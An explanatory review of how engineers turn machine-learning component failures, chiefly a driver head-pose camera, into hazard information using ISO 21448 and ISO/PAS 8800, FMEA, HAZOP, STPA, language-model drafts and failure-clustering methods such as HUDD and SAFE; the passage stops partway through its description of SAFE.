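# Turning Machine Learning Failures into Hazard Information for Safety-Critical Systems

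## Hazard information, and why a failing network does not supply it

A safety-critical system is one whose malfunction can injure people or damage property or the environment. Car brakes, flight controls and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor are examples. Engineers who build such a system carry out a safety analysis, in which they list the ways it could do harm, judge how likely and how severe each would be, and design safeguards. A growing number of these systems contain machine learning (ML) components, such as pedestrian detectors in cars, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

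When an ML component fails in a test, engineers see a wrong output for an array of numbers. For their safety analysis, they need hazard information, which is a statement that people can reason about. It gives the condition under which the component fails, the form the failure takes, the effect on the whole system, how often the condition occurs and, if known, the cause. Researchers have proposed many ways of getting this information, from going through lists of guide words before any test to using software afterwards to sort the images on which the component failed.

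### A driver's head in a camera image

A car can monitor its driver with a camera. An ML component estimates from each image which way the driver's head points, and the car sounds a warning if the head points away from the road for too long. IEE, which supplies sensing equipment to carmakers, is developing head-pose components for in-car monitoring, and a research group at the University of Luxembourg has used them as test cases for several years.

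In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) trained a network to sort grey images of a head into nine poses: straight, reclined, looking up, and six kinds of turn to the left or right. They trained it on 16,013 simulated images, made from six computer models of faces, and tested it on 2,825 images made from a different face. It chose the right pose for 94 percent of the training images but only 44 percent of the test images, misjudging 1,580 of them. The new face explains part of the drop, since six faces are few to learn from and each further face model takes expensive manual work. Two later head-pose components did little better with real photographs, scoring about 51 percent each when tuned on pictures of one person and tested on 500 pictures of another.

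The test run yields 1,580 pictures, each with the correct pose and the pose that the component chose. An engineer who wants hazard information has to look through them for something they share. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) describes this as normal practice, but expensive and prone to error. An engineer may notice that the head is turned left in many of the pictures and miss that the light also falls from a particular angle. The engineer needs to generalise from single pictures, such as one of a head turned by 43 degrees, to a rule, such as that the component fails when the head turns by more than 40 degrees.

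The table shows a complete statement for an invented case. The angles come from an example the same authors gave for a component that estimates gaze.

| What the engineer has to state | Head-pose example |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The head is turned by more than 60 degrees and the illumination angle is above 45 degrees, so that shadow covers both eyes |
| Failure | The component outputs "straight" for a head turned to the left |
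| Effect on the system | The car gives no warning to a driver who is looking away from the road |
| Exposure | The share of driving time in which a turned head and such a shadow coincide |
| Cause | The training images contained few heads in that pose and light |

The list of misjudged images does not contain the information needed for the third or fourth row. The effect depends on how the rest of the car uses the output, and the exposure depends on how people drive and where the sun is. The test images cannot establish the exposure either, because whoever assembled them decided how many turned heads to include.

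The stated cause of a failure is often a guess, and these guesses differ in kind. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) describes groups of failed head-pose images from the same line of research. In one group, an eye is hidden from the camera, which seems to confuse the component. In two others, the head is close to the border between two poses, and the training set lacked such images. The hidden eye is a feature of the scene and helps an engineer estimate exposure, while the gap in the training set comes from how people built the component and directly suggests a repair.

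### From a fault to harm

A failure is an output that differs from the correct one by more than the task allows. For a component that picks from a list of classes, any wrong class is a failure. For one that outputs a measurement, somebody who knows the application has to set a limit on the error. IEE's engineers, for instance, accept a component that marks points on a face as long as the average error stays below four pixels.

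Harm is injury to people, or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. An inattentive driver in a car that gives no warning is in a hazardous situation, but nobody is harmed if the road ahead stays empty. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

Safety engineers traditionally connect these terms in a chain. Suppose a program without machine learning counts the seconds for which the driver has looked away, and a programmer has typed the limit as 20 seconds where the specification gives 2. The mistyped line is the fault. When the driver looks away for more than 2 seconds, the program holds the wrong internal value, "still within the limit", which is the error. The program then sends no alarm signal, which is the failure, and the car drives on with an unwarned driver, which is the hazard.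 An analyst can follow the chain in both directions. Starting from the missing alarm, she can trace the code back to the mistyped line, correct it, and show that the correction is right by comparing it with the specification.

ISO 26262, carmakers' main functional safety standard, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. It assumes that a function is safe if it works as intended, which is doubtful for a camera that must interpret a scene. ISO (2022), the international standards body, therefore added ISO 21448. This standard covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when no part is faulty but the specification has gaps or the technology cannot handle the situation. ISO calls either shortcoming a functional insufficiency, and in the standard's introduction it names machine learning as a case where such problems matter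 particularly.

The chain in ISO 21448 starts in the outside world with a triggering condition, a specific circumstance, such as low sun on a turned head, that activates the insufficiency. Some researchers call this a "hazard-triggering event". The component then gives a poor output, which alone or together with other poor outputs leads to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. In an ISO example similar to the head-pose case, a car steers itself and keeps its speed on a motorway while the driver supervises, and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. For harm to occur, the driver has to be inattentive, one triggering condition has to make the camera miss this, and another has to make the car follow a wrong path. An analyst who knows only the component's error rate cannot tell how often all three will coincide.

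### Where the trace breaks for a learned component

The ML component in most of this research is a neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large network has millions or billions of them. During training, an algorithm changes the parameters little by little to reduce the loss, a score that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data.

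Each layer turns the input into a new list of numbers. This list is called an embedding, and it is the network's internal representation of the input. Two images with quite different pixels can have embeddings that are close together if the network processes them alike, so embeddings offer a way to compare the images on which the network failed.

Vision-language models, which engineers train on images and text together, matter for safety analysis because they connect images with words. Some, such as CLIP, can score how well a phrase like "a face in shadow" fits a photograph. Others write their own descriptions of images.

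An engineer who tries to trace a misjudged head back to a fault finds no mistyped line. The program that runs the network may be entirely correct. Training set the network's parameters, and no single one of them means "ignore shadows". *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, lists the usual causes of errors in computer vision. The training data may have gaps, or some of it may be labelled wrongly. Training tends to favour common cases over rare ones. A network may also rely on a coincidence, as one did that told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. These are faults in a loose sense, but they lie in the data and in the way training works, so reading the code will not reveal them.

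The specification is missing as well. According to the committee, a learned component is specified by its training examples, which are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. The engineers in the head-pose case can define "turned left" in degrees of rotation, but they cannot write down which arrangements of grey values, the component's only input, count as a head turned left.

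Pixel inputs add another difficulty. A conventional component receives named quantities, such as speed or brake pressure, and an analyst can ask what would happen if the speed reading were too high. The same question about the brightness of one pixel has no useful answer. It is also hard to tell whether the training data covers a given situation because, as the National Academies point out, almost every image is far from every other in raw pixel values. Two pictures of the same driver taken a minute apart may differ in most of their pixels, while an important change, such as an eye now hidden behind the nose, affects very few of them.

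### The complaint that methods are lacking

Researchers in this field often begin by complaining that engineers lack a systematic way to handle these problems. Fahmy and colleagues opened their 2020 paper by noting "a lack of methods" for ensuring the functional safety of components built on neural networks. Wan (2025) wrote in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, that "no mature methodology exists to systematically identify triggering conditions".

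These statements deserve some caution because each introduces a method that the writer is about to propose, and a gap in the literature is the usual reason to propose one. They also differ in scope. Fahmy and colleagues' sentence covers the whole task of assuring safety, though the shortcomings they go on to describe are narrower. Engineers already had heatmaps, images whose colours mark the pixels that counted most towards an output, but they had to compare large numbers of them by eye. A tool called MODE could select images for retraining, but it did not separate one cause of failure from another. Wan's complaint concerns a single step that ISO 21448 requires, so it could be entirely correct even if there are good tools for analysing failures that tests have found.

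The National Academies committee's assessment carries more weight because the committee had no tool of its own to promote. The committee describes hazard analysis as the first step of a functional safety assessment. In this step, engineers identify hazards and the causes and consequences of component failures. They then estimate likelihood and severity in the risk assessment. The five rows of the head-pose table contain roughly the information engineers need for these two steps.

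The committee then explains why safety requirements are hard to state precisely once a system contains ML components. For large vision models, it writes, "it is not clear how to specify properties at a semantic level", that is, in terms of what an image shows, such as whether it contains a car. Mathematical proof offers little help. Some techniques can certify that a network's output will stay the same under certain small changes to the pixels, but they do not scale to large networks, and a change in the weather is not a small change to the pixels. Verification, the committee writes, "is forced to rely on testing". Engineers test whether their data covers the conditions of use, how often the component errs, and whether it has learned to depend on coincidences like the snow behind the bears.

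The committee notes that a 5 percent error rate is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, whereas standards for critical software consider failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose, because mislabelling one photograph is different from the failure of a subsystem, and a car that takes many pictures a second can survive mislabelling some of them. But it shows why the committee expects engineers to design the surrounding system around a component that will sometimes be wrong, which requires knowing when the errors occur.

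For that purpose the committee recommends dividing the conditions of use into a catalogue of scenarios and measuring error rates separately in each. It considers the current tools weak for finding out why a component fails. It says that explanations highlighting image regions or influential training examples work like a programmer's debugger and take just as much labour. The National Academies add that the opacity of ML models makes it hard to pinpoint why one performs well or badly, and they call the evaluation of whole systems in their setting "largely a green field". The committee mainly objects that existing methods take too much labour and that researchers have concentrated on components and neglected the systems around them.

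### What the road-vehicle standards ask for

The search for triggering conditions is central to ISO 21448. Engineers first identify hazards, evaluate the risk and decide how much remaining risk they will accept. They must then identify potential functional insufficiencies and potential triggering conditions, and estimate whether the system's response to those conditions is acceptable. A condition remains "potential" in the standard until someone has established that it sets off the reaction. Later clauses cover the evaluation of known hazardous scenarios and the risk from unknown ones.

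ISO describes its *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) as a general argument framework with guidance, and engineers are largely free to choose their own methods. The guidance on analysing scenarios and systems is in an annex marked "informative", which means it contains no requirements. The 2022 edition is still current. The committee in charge began studying a working draft of its successor in July 2026, so a replacement is probably some way off.

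The second document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, is more recent and deals with AI directly. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the AI elements in a vehicle. It contains a model of how errors in these elements arise, classes of root causes, a way of deriving safety requirements and a clause on safety analysis. One subclause covers safety analysis based on test results, which is the step from misjudged images to hazard information, but it takes up less than a page of the 172-page document.

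ISO states in its introduction that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or the product that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. It instead sets out principles for an argument that each project has to construct for itself. It also excludes hazard analysis and risk analysis, which it assigns to vehicle-level work under the older standards. In the head-pose case, one group of engineers would therefore study why the component misjudges turned heads, and another would study what happens in a car that fails to warn its driver. Someone has to describe the first group's findings to the second in terms that both understand.

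ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, and a multi-part successor is in development. Its first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, will define the vocabulary and became a registered ISO project in October 2026. For now, an engineer who wants to comply knows what to look for but has wide freedom, and little help, in deciding how to look for it.

### Four tests for a method

The needs of safety analysis suggest four tests for any method that describes failures. Its descriptions must be understandable to people, true of the component, connected to an effect on the system, and useful to someone who wants to fix the problem.

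Forty similar images are easier to study than 1,580 assorted ones, but an engineer still has to describe what they have in common, and two engineers may describe it differently. A rule such as "head turned by more than 60 degrees" leaves less room for such differences. But a rule may grow so long, with exceptions to its exceptions, that nobody can picture the situation it covers.

A clear description of when a component fails can still be false. Fahmy and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper that an automatic search may produce failed images that all show people with blue eyes and heads turned by 45 degrees, even though eye colour does not affect the output. An engineer has to compare failures with successes to check whether a shared feature matters. The 2020 head-pose component failed on 56 percent of its test images, so a feature that appears in most of the failed images may well appear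 in most of the others too. New images that meet the stated condition provide better evidence, because the component should fail on them far more often than on other images if the description is true.

Accuracy figures count all mistakes equally, whatever their effect on the system. Suppose a driver's head is turned left. If the component outputs "turned top-left", the car can still tell that the driver is looking away, and the warning sounds. If it outputs "straight", the driver hears nothing. According to *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), a root cause is useful to safety analysis because it represents a usage scenario, and engineers who know their field can judge how likely that scenario is, how it would affect safety and what countermeasures are possible. Engineers still have to make those judgements, and turning a described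 failure into the probability of a hazard takes a further calculation.

A description that supports a fix tells engineers which remedy to try. If the training data lacks borderline poses, engineers can collect more images of them and retrain the component. If the component fails because the camera cannot see one eye, more such images may not help, and a second camera or another sensor may be better. If neither remedy works, the manufacturer can restrict the conditions in which the function operates, provided the car can recognise those conditions during driving. "Head turned and face in shadow" is a poor candidate for such a restriction, because the car would have to detect the turned head with the component that fails on it.

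## Listing failure modes in advance with guide words and failure tables

Engineers can start collecting hazard information before they have any test results. They go through the parts of a system, ask how each could go wrong, and write the answers in a table. Safety engineers worked this way on chemical plants and spacecraft long before machine learning, and researchers have adapted three of their techniques to ML components.

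### FMEA, HAZOP and STPA

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's components. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) set out its steps in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, an interview study of how ML practitioners might use such methods. Analysts list a component's functions and the ways each could go wrong (its failure modes). For each failure mode, they record the effect and score its severity from 1 to 10. They then identify a cause and score its likelihood, and identify the checks that might catch the failure and score those too. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number and address the failure modes with the highest numbers first. For this ranking to make sense, the score for the checks has to rise as a failure gets harder to detect.

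For the head-pose camera, an analyst might give the failure mode "outputs 'straight' for a turned head" a severity score of 9 and a detection score of 8, because little else in the car would reveal the mistake. The risk priority number is then 144 if she scores occurrence at 2, and 432 if she scores it at 6. Before any test, she has little basis for choosing between those two occurrence scores.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a team exercise that the chemical industry developed in the 1970s. The team divides a plan of the plant into sections and lists the quantities that matter in each, such as the flow and pressure in a pipe. It then pairs each quantity with a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". Pairing "more" with "pressure" gives the deviation "too much pressure", and the team discusses its possible causes, its consequences and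 how to prevent it. Analysts adapt the words to their field. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), for example, a wrong value can mean misread sensor data or excessive force from a robot.

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer method, analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In the head-pose case, the loss is an injury and the hazard is a moving car whose driver is looking away and has had no warning. Analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller gets. Here a program controls the warning and gets the direction of the driver's head from the camera. Next they look for unsafe control actions, such as a warning that fails to sound when the driver looks away, sounds when she is attentive, comes too late or stops too soon.

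In the last step, the analysts write scenarios that explain each unsafe action. The component may output "straight" for a turned head, or it may be right but the driver has switched the warning off after too many false alarms. An FMEA of the head-pose component could easily miss the second scenario, because the component is working when the harm occurs.

### Guide words for the output

*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts HAZOP to cameras and other sensors. An existing shortened version of HAZOP for software assumes simple data such as single numbers. Camera images are much richer, so Molloy and McDermid went back to the full list of guide words. They apply the words to the vehicle's internal picture of its surroundings, because the part that makes driving decisions cannot check that picture against anything else.

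Their ten guide words include "not" for an object the system misses, "as well as" for an object it detects that is not there, and "other than" for a wrong class. A Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light is an example of "other than", and a driver behind would not expect the car to slow down. Some deviations are harmless. In one of their pictures, the system misses a pedestrian partly hidden behind another but detects the person most at risk.

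They added "intermittent" because of experience with real malfunctions. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In the seconds before the crash, its software repeatedly changed its classification of her and discarded the record of her movement each time. At one point it therefore predicted that she would move along the turning lanes and not across the road.

In the head-pose case, the same guide word leads to a failure that can occur even when the component is highly accurate. Suppose the program that counts how long the driver has looked away restarts from zero whenever the component outputs "straight". If the camera takes 30 pictures a second, one wrong "straight" a second keeps the count below the 2-second limit, so the warning would never sound even though the component was right on 29 pictures out of 30.

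Molloy and McDermid's analysts work through one driving scenario at a time and record the results in a table. The example below uses the same columns, with invented entries for the head-pose camera.

| Column | Entry for the head-pose camera |
|---|---|
| Function | Driver monitoring |
| Parameter | Direction of the head |
| Guide word | Other than |
| Deviation | The component outputs "straight" for a head turned to the left |
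| Hazard | The car gives no warning to a driver who is looking away |
| Situation | Motorway, with the car steering itself |
| Consequence | The driver does not react when the car drifts out of its lane, and a collision may follow |
| Causes | Shadow covers both eyes; the training images contained few such heads; the camera is faulty |
| Derived safety requirement | The car also checks the steering-wheel sensor, and warns the driver if either source suggests inattention |

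The guide word leads quickly to the failure and its effect on the system. The causes are harder to find, and an analyst who had seen no test results might not think of the shadow. In Molloy and McDermid's tables for a lane-centring system, the same few causes appear in row after row, including a malfunctioning camera, "incorrect interpretation of camera data" and environmental factors that obscure the markings. The second just restates the failure. The third could mean snow, glare or a parked lorry, and an engineer cannot estimate exposure until she knows which.

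### Guide words for the scene

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Technology got closer to triggering conditions in *CV-HAZOP* (2015) by applying guide words to the scene in front of the camera. They divided the path of light from its source to the algorithm into seven places where information can be lost: the light sources, the medium the light passes through, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. They described these places with 52 parameters and paired each one with 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several, so the final checklist had 947 entries. The work took nine vision experts a year.

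The team's examples include light that reaches the sensor from an unexpected direction and an object that hides part of another. An analyst of the head-pose camera could use the first example to identify low sun on the driver's face as a condition, and the second to identify an eye hidden from view. Both conditions matter in the head-pose research, though she would find them among more than 900 others.

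There is some evidence that the listed hazards predict poor performance. Zendel and colleagues tested six stereo vision algorithms, which estimate distance from pairs of images, and found that they performed clearly worse where the hazards occurred than they did on average. A follow-up, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017), tested nine algorithms and again found that images with listed hazards tended to be the difficult ones. These results support using the checklist as a guide to what is hard for stereo algorithms in general, but an engineer still has to test her own component to find out which entries affect it.

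The follow-up also corrected a weakness of the first version, whose entries were so general that analysts interpreted them differently. For stereo vision, the team rewrote the relevant entries to state exactly what a test image must show, then searched five widely used image collections for at least one example of each. Many critical situations appeared in none of the collections. Test planners can use this result to see which images are missing before they run any algorithm.

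Finding one image per entry tests each hazard separately, but the invented head-pose failure occurs only when a turned head and a shadow appear together. The 947 entries form almost 448,000 pairs. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) warns of this combinatorial explosion when testers try to cover the list systematically. Software can reduce the work of finding images, but someone still has to choose which combinations to test. Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, uses classifiers that detect visual hazards to pick candidate test images from raw recordings.

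### Correct outputs that cause harm

Guide words direct attention to deviations, but a component can also contribute to harm when its output is correct. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and NASA's Ames Research Center, account for this in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*. They compare the error in an output with three limits: what counts as accurate, what the requirements allow, and what is safe for the system. Because engineers set the safety limit separately, an output can be accurate and still unsafe.

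They also distinguish expected performance, which is consistent with what developers saw during validation, from unexpected performance. Together the two distinctions give four modes. The table's middle column gives the authors' examples, and the right-hand column applies each mode to the head-pose camera.

| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues | Head-pose camera |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car correctly measures its distance to lane markings that are no longer valid, and leaves its lane | The driver's head is straight, as the component reports, but her eyes are on a phone in her lap |
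| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is | The component outputs "straight" for a turned head, at about the error rate seen in validation |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone banks left, which its training rewards, towards an aircraft that banks right as the rules of the air require | A passenger leans into the picture, and the component correctly reports the passenger's pose |
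| Unexpected with error | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background | Low sun produces a shadow that was absent from validation, and the component outputs "straight" |

The driver with the phone is an important case because the component has not failed. It would estimate her head pose correctly, so no analysis of misjudged images could reveal the problem. Analysts will notice that head pose is a poor substitute for attention only if they compare what the component measures with the information the car needs.

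Smith and colleagues recommend different remedies for the two halves of the table. Developers can largely prevent the expected modes by adding known hazardous conditions to the training data or penalising them in the loss. For the unexpected modes, they must rely more on monitoring during operation and on backup systems. But whether an output is expected depends on what the developers have already thought of. Once a team has added low sun to its validation images, the failure in the last row belongs in the second. Smith and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and they exclude interactions between components.

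### Looking for causes in development

Many causes of ML failures arise before the component runs, such as a mislabelled image. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends HAZOP to cover them, in a method called HILLS. Analysts study three levels in turn: the whole system, the ML lifecycle (collecting data, labelling it and training) and the inside of the model. The paper applies HILLS to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and the object detector YOLO to find a dock and steer into it. The table gives one of the paper's rows from each level.

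| | System | ML lifecycle | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | Data flow from camera to classifier | Labelling | Feature extraction |
| Deviation | No action | Wrong label | Wrong extraction |
| Hazard or latent hazard | Erratic trajectory | Low prediction accuracy | Wrong outputs |
| Cause | No data from the sensor | People make labelling mistakes | Unsuitable training settings |
| Remedy | Acoustic guidance as a second source | Check the labels | Use explanation methods to locate the problem |

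Problems at the two lower levels are called latent hazards because they can cause harm only through the system above them. The method also adds guide words such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed", where "perturbed" means that an attacker has altered the data. Analysts may stop before the lowest level if they have already found and dealt with every hazard.

Connecting the levels is harder. If the same guide word appears at two levels, as in "no action" and "no localisation", the analysts check whether one deviation causes the other. Qi and colleagues admit that the choice of guide words is subjective, so two experts may describe the same problem in different words and miss the connection. They also sketch a network of causes with probabilities, somewhat like a fault tree, but the numbers are only illustrative. The rows for the inside of the model are the weakest. One lists too few layers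 as the cause and adding more as the remedy. That advice could apply to any network, and the row doesn't describe any circumstance in which this vehicle would miss its dock.

Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries, has published a method that deals only with development. It treats making a model as a production process and applies the kind of FMEA that manufacturers use for assembly lines. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, divides the process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and supplies a template already filled with failure modes, causes and good practices. According to one entry, a model may learn from the wrong season if data collection takes too long.

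The template might have helped with the 2020 head-pose component, whose developers trained it on images from only six face models. The data-collection step lists insufficient data as a possible failure and recommends diverse and representative samples. That would have given a reviewer a reason to ask about the six faces, although the template could not have shown which poses the component would handle poorly. Some remedies do not fit their failures well. For example, the recommended practice for data that arrives too late is to check its quality, which does not address the delay. The authors describe the method as one part of a larger safety programme and leave a worked demonstration of its benefits to future work.

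### Drafts by language models

Filling in these tables is slow, and researchers have begun to use language models for the first draft. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o for an STPA of an app that recommends walking trails. The model helped them list 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Identifying the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They then used the model, under human supervision, to merge the hazards into 50.

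Some of the 50 are valuable, such as the danger that the app recommends a trail during hazardous conditions. Others hardly count as hazards. For example, that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard" is, in STPA's terms, a missing safeguard and not a state that leads to harm. The authors leave it to the developers to judge relevance and importance, so someone with experience still has to read the list.

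In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave the model less freedom. Their software creates four empty slots for every control action, one for each way the action could be unsafe. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. But the model also lists the controllers and their actions, and any controller it omits gets no slots.

The study used five models to analyze an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system, and GPT-4o listed 45. These counts don't show whether the shorter lists omit real dangers, the longer ones contain spurious or repeated entries, or the models divided the systems more or less finely. Most counts changed little when four of the models were rerun with other random seeds, but a model can make the same omission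 every time. All five models are well behind the best ones now available.

Tetteh and colleagues measured a different kind of error more directly, using 20 requests they wrote to provoke bad habits such as inventing a safety standard or expressing too much confidence. Giving the model 21 written rules raised its average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Instructions can therefore make the drafts more disciplined, but the test did not measure how often the model misses hazards or lists spurious ones. For that, researchers would have to compare the drafts with experts' lists or known accidents. Related work exists in other industries. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a paper on medical devices, cites one study of whether language models can carry out a HAZOP without people and another that uses them to improve an FMEA.

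### Component tables and system failures

Some safety engineers doubt that FMEA suits ML at all. Khlaaf (2023) makes this case in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security company Trail of Bits. FMEA comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause and recur until somebody changes the design. Khlaaf adds that a method that examines parts misses failures that emerge from the behaviour of the whole system.

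The head-pose camera illustrates both points. Engineers can measure the failure rate of a worn bearing on a test bench, but a trained head-pose network normally gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same image, so its failure rate on the road depends on how often such images occur. An occurrence score for the network alone therefore has little meaning. As for emergent failures, a network that is right on 29 pictures out of 30 may meet its accuracy requirement, and a timer that restarts at each "straight" may work as designed. Separate failure tables for the network and the timer could both look satisfactory even though the car never warns its driver.

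Khlaaf herself answers the second point by saying that engineers are meant to use FMEA for component defects, within a wider analysis of the system's behaviour. Many of those who adapt such methods to ML agree. Smith and colleagues intend their failure modes for use alongside FMEA, and Molloy and McDermid assume that engineers have already analysed the hazards of the whole vehicle. This answer is sound if somebody does the wider analysis and passes the results to the people who study the component. It does not solve the problem with the occurrence score, which needs data on the conditions of use.

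HAZOP and STPA do not need such a score, but they depend heavily on the people who carry them out. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) reports that the success of a HAZOP depends greatly on the analysts' ability and on how the team works together, and that there is no systematic method for adapting the guide words to a new field. Two competent teams could therefore produce different tables for the same camera, and neither could tell from the tables alone which entries were true of the camera.

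Engineers can use the tables to decide where to look first. The 2020 head-pose component distinguishes nine poses and can mistake each for any of the other eight, so there are 72 possible confusions. An analyst can list all 72 before any test and pick out the eight in which the component outputs "straight" for another pose, since these are the ones that can silence the warning. But she cannot predict how the 1,580 misjudged test images are spread over the 72 confusions, or whether the images within one confusion share a feature such as a shadow or a hidden eye. To find out, she has to sort the images.

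## Grouping failing inputs by likely cause

Clustering software, which groups similar items without needing labelled examples, can do the first round of sorting. The University of Luxembourg group has used it since 2020 to sort the images on which a component fails. They reason that images on which the component fails for the same reason should resemble each other, either in how the failing network processes them or in the features another network extracts from them. An engineer could then look at a few images from each cluster and work out what they share.

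The researchers call such a group a root-cause cluster. The name implies that the failures share a cause, but the software measures only how similar they are. Showing that they share a cause requires separate evidence.

### Clustering by what drove the output

Fahmy and colleagues proposed Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs (deep neural networks), or HUDD, in 2020. It compares failed images by their heatmaps, which it computes for the network's inner layers instead of the pixels. Each number in an inner layer comes from a small computing unit called a neuron.

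The technique behind these heatmaps is layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score of the class that the network chose and passes this score backwards through the layers. Each neuron hands its share, called its relevance, down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to how much each contributed. For a simple layer, the relevance of neuron $i$ is

$$R_i=\sum_k \frac{z_{ik}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'k}}\,R_k, \qquad z_{ik}=a_i\,w_{ik}^{+}$$

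Here $k$ runs over the neurons in the layer above, $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, and $w_{ik}^{+}$ is the weight of the connection between neurons $i$ and $k$, with negative weights set to zero. If a neuron with relevance 0.6 receives contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons below, it passes relevances of 0.4 and 0.2 back to them. The total relevance of each lower neuron is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons above.

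The heatmap $H_x^L$ of image $x$ at layer $L$ is the table of these relevances. HUDD rescales every entry to lie between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values found at that layer, and then measures how far apart two images $a$ and $b$ are:

$$d_L(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(\tilde H_a^L[i,j]-\tilde H_b^L[i,j]\right)^2}$$

where $\tilde H$ is the rescaled heatmap. This is ordinary Euclidean distance, applied to thousands of numbers instead of two or three.

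Next comes hierarchical clustering. Every image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. Somebody or something has to decide when to stop merging and which layer's heatmaps to use. HUDD makes both decisions with one score, the weighted intra-cluster distance:

$$\mathrm{WICD}(L)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{|C_j|}{|C|}\,\mathrm{ICD}(C_j)$$

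Here $K$ is the number of clusters, $|C_j|$ is the number of images in cluster $j$, $|C|$ is the number of images in all clusters, and $\mathrm{ICD}(C_j)$ is the average distance between pairs of images in cluster $j$. As $K$ grows, the score falls steeply and then levels off. HUDD chooses the $K$ at the bend. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the lowest score.

The score is a rough guide to the best layer. The weights $|C_j|/|C|$ already add up to one, so dividing by $K$ as well favours layers with more clusters. Distances also grow with the number of entries in a heatmap, so a larger layer will tend to score worse even if it separates the causes equally well. In AlexNet, the network design used for the head-pose component, one layer has 43,264 entries and a later one has 4,096.

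For the head-pose component, HUDD sorted the 1,580 failed images into 17 clusters. An engineer who looks at five images from each cluster inspects 85 images, or about 5 percent of the failures. Across six components, this share ranged from 1.5 to 23 percent.

For a component that estimates gaze, some clusters of failing images showed a barely visible pupil, and others showed a gaze close to the border between two classes. One cluster contained eyes looking straight at the middle, a direction for which the developers had defined no class. The component gave these images several different wrong outputs, so a table of failures sorted by which classes were confused would have scattered them over several rows. Grouping them together suggests a single remedy, which is to add a class.

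A simulator generated the head-pose images, so Fahmy and colleagues knew the exact head angle and lamp position in each. They counted a cluster as explained if one of the listed angles varied at most half as much within the cluster as among all the failures, and if that angle's average was near a value where they expected errors, such as the border between two poses. Fifteen of the 17 clusters passed, but the test was fairly lenient, because the values that counted as "near" cover about half the range of angles and a cluster could pass on either the horizontal or the vertical angle.

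The two clusters that did not pass are more persuasive. Their images showed white teeth, which stand out in a grey picture and were not visible in the training images. An analyst working from a list of guide words would be unlikely to consider visible teeth as a cause of failure.

### Clustering without access to the network

To use HUDD, engineers need access to the network's internals and must add relevance propagation to its code. Manufacturers often buy components they cannot inspect or change. For these cases, *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), by the same group, introduced SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction).

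SAFE feeds each failed image to VGG-16, an image-recognition network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. VGG-16 turns the image into 512 numbers that capture features such as edges, corners and shapes. SAFE then reduces these to 256 numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most.

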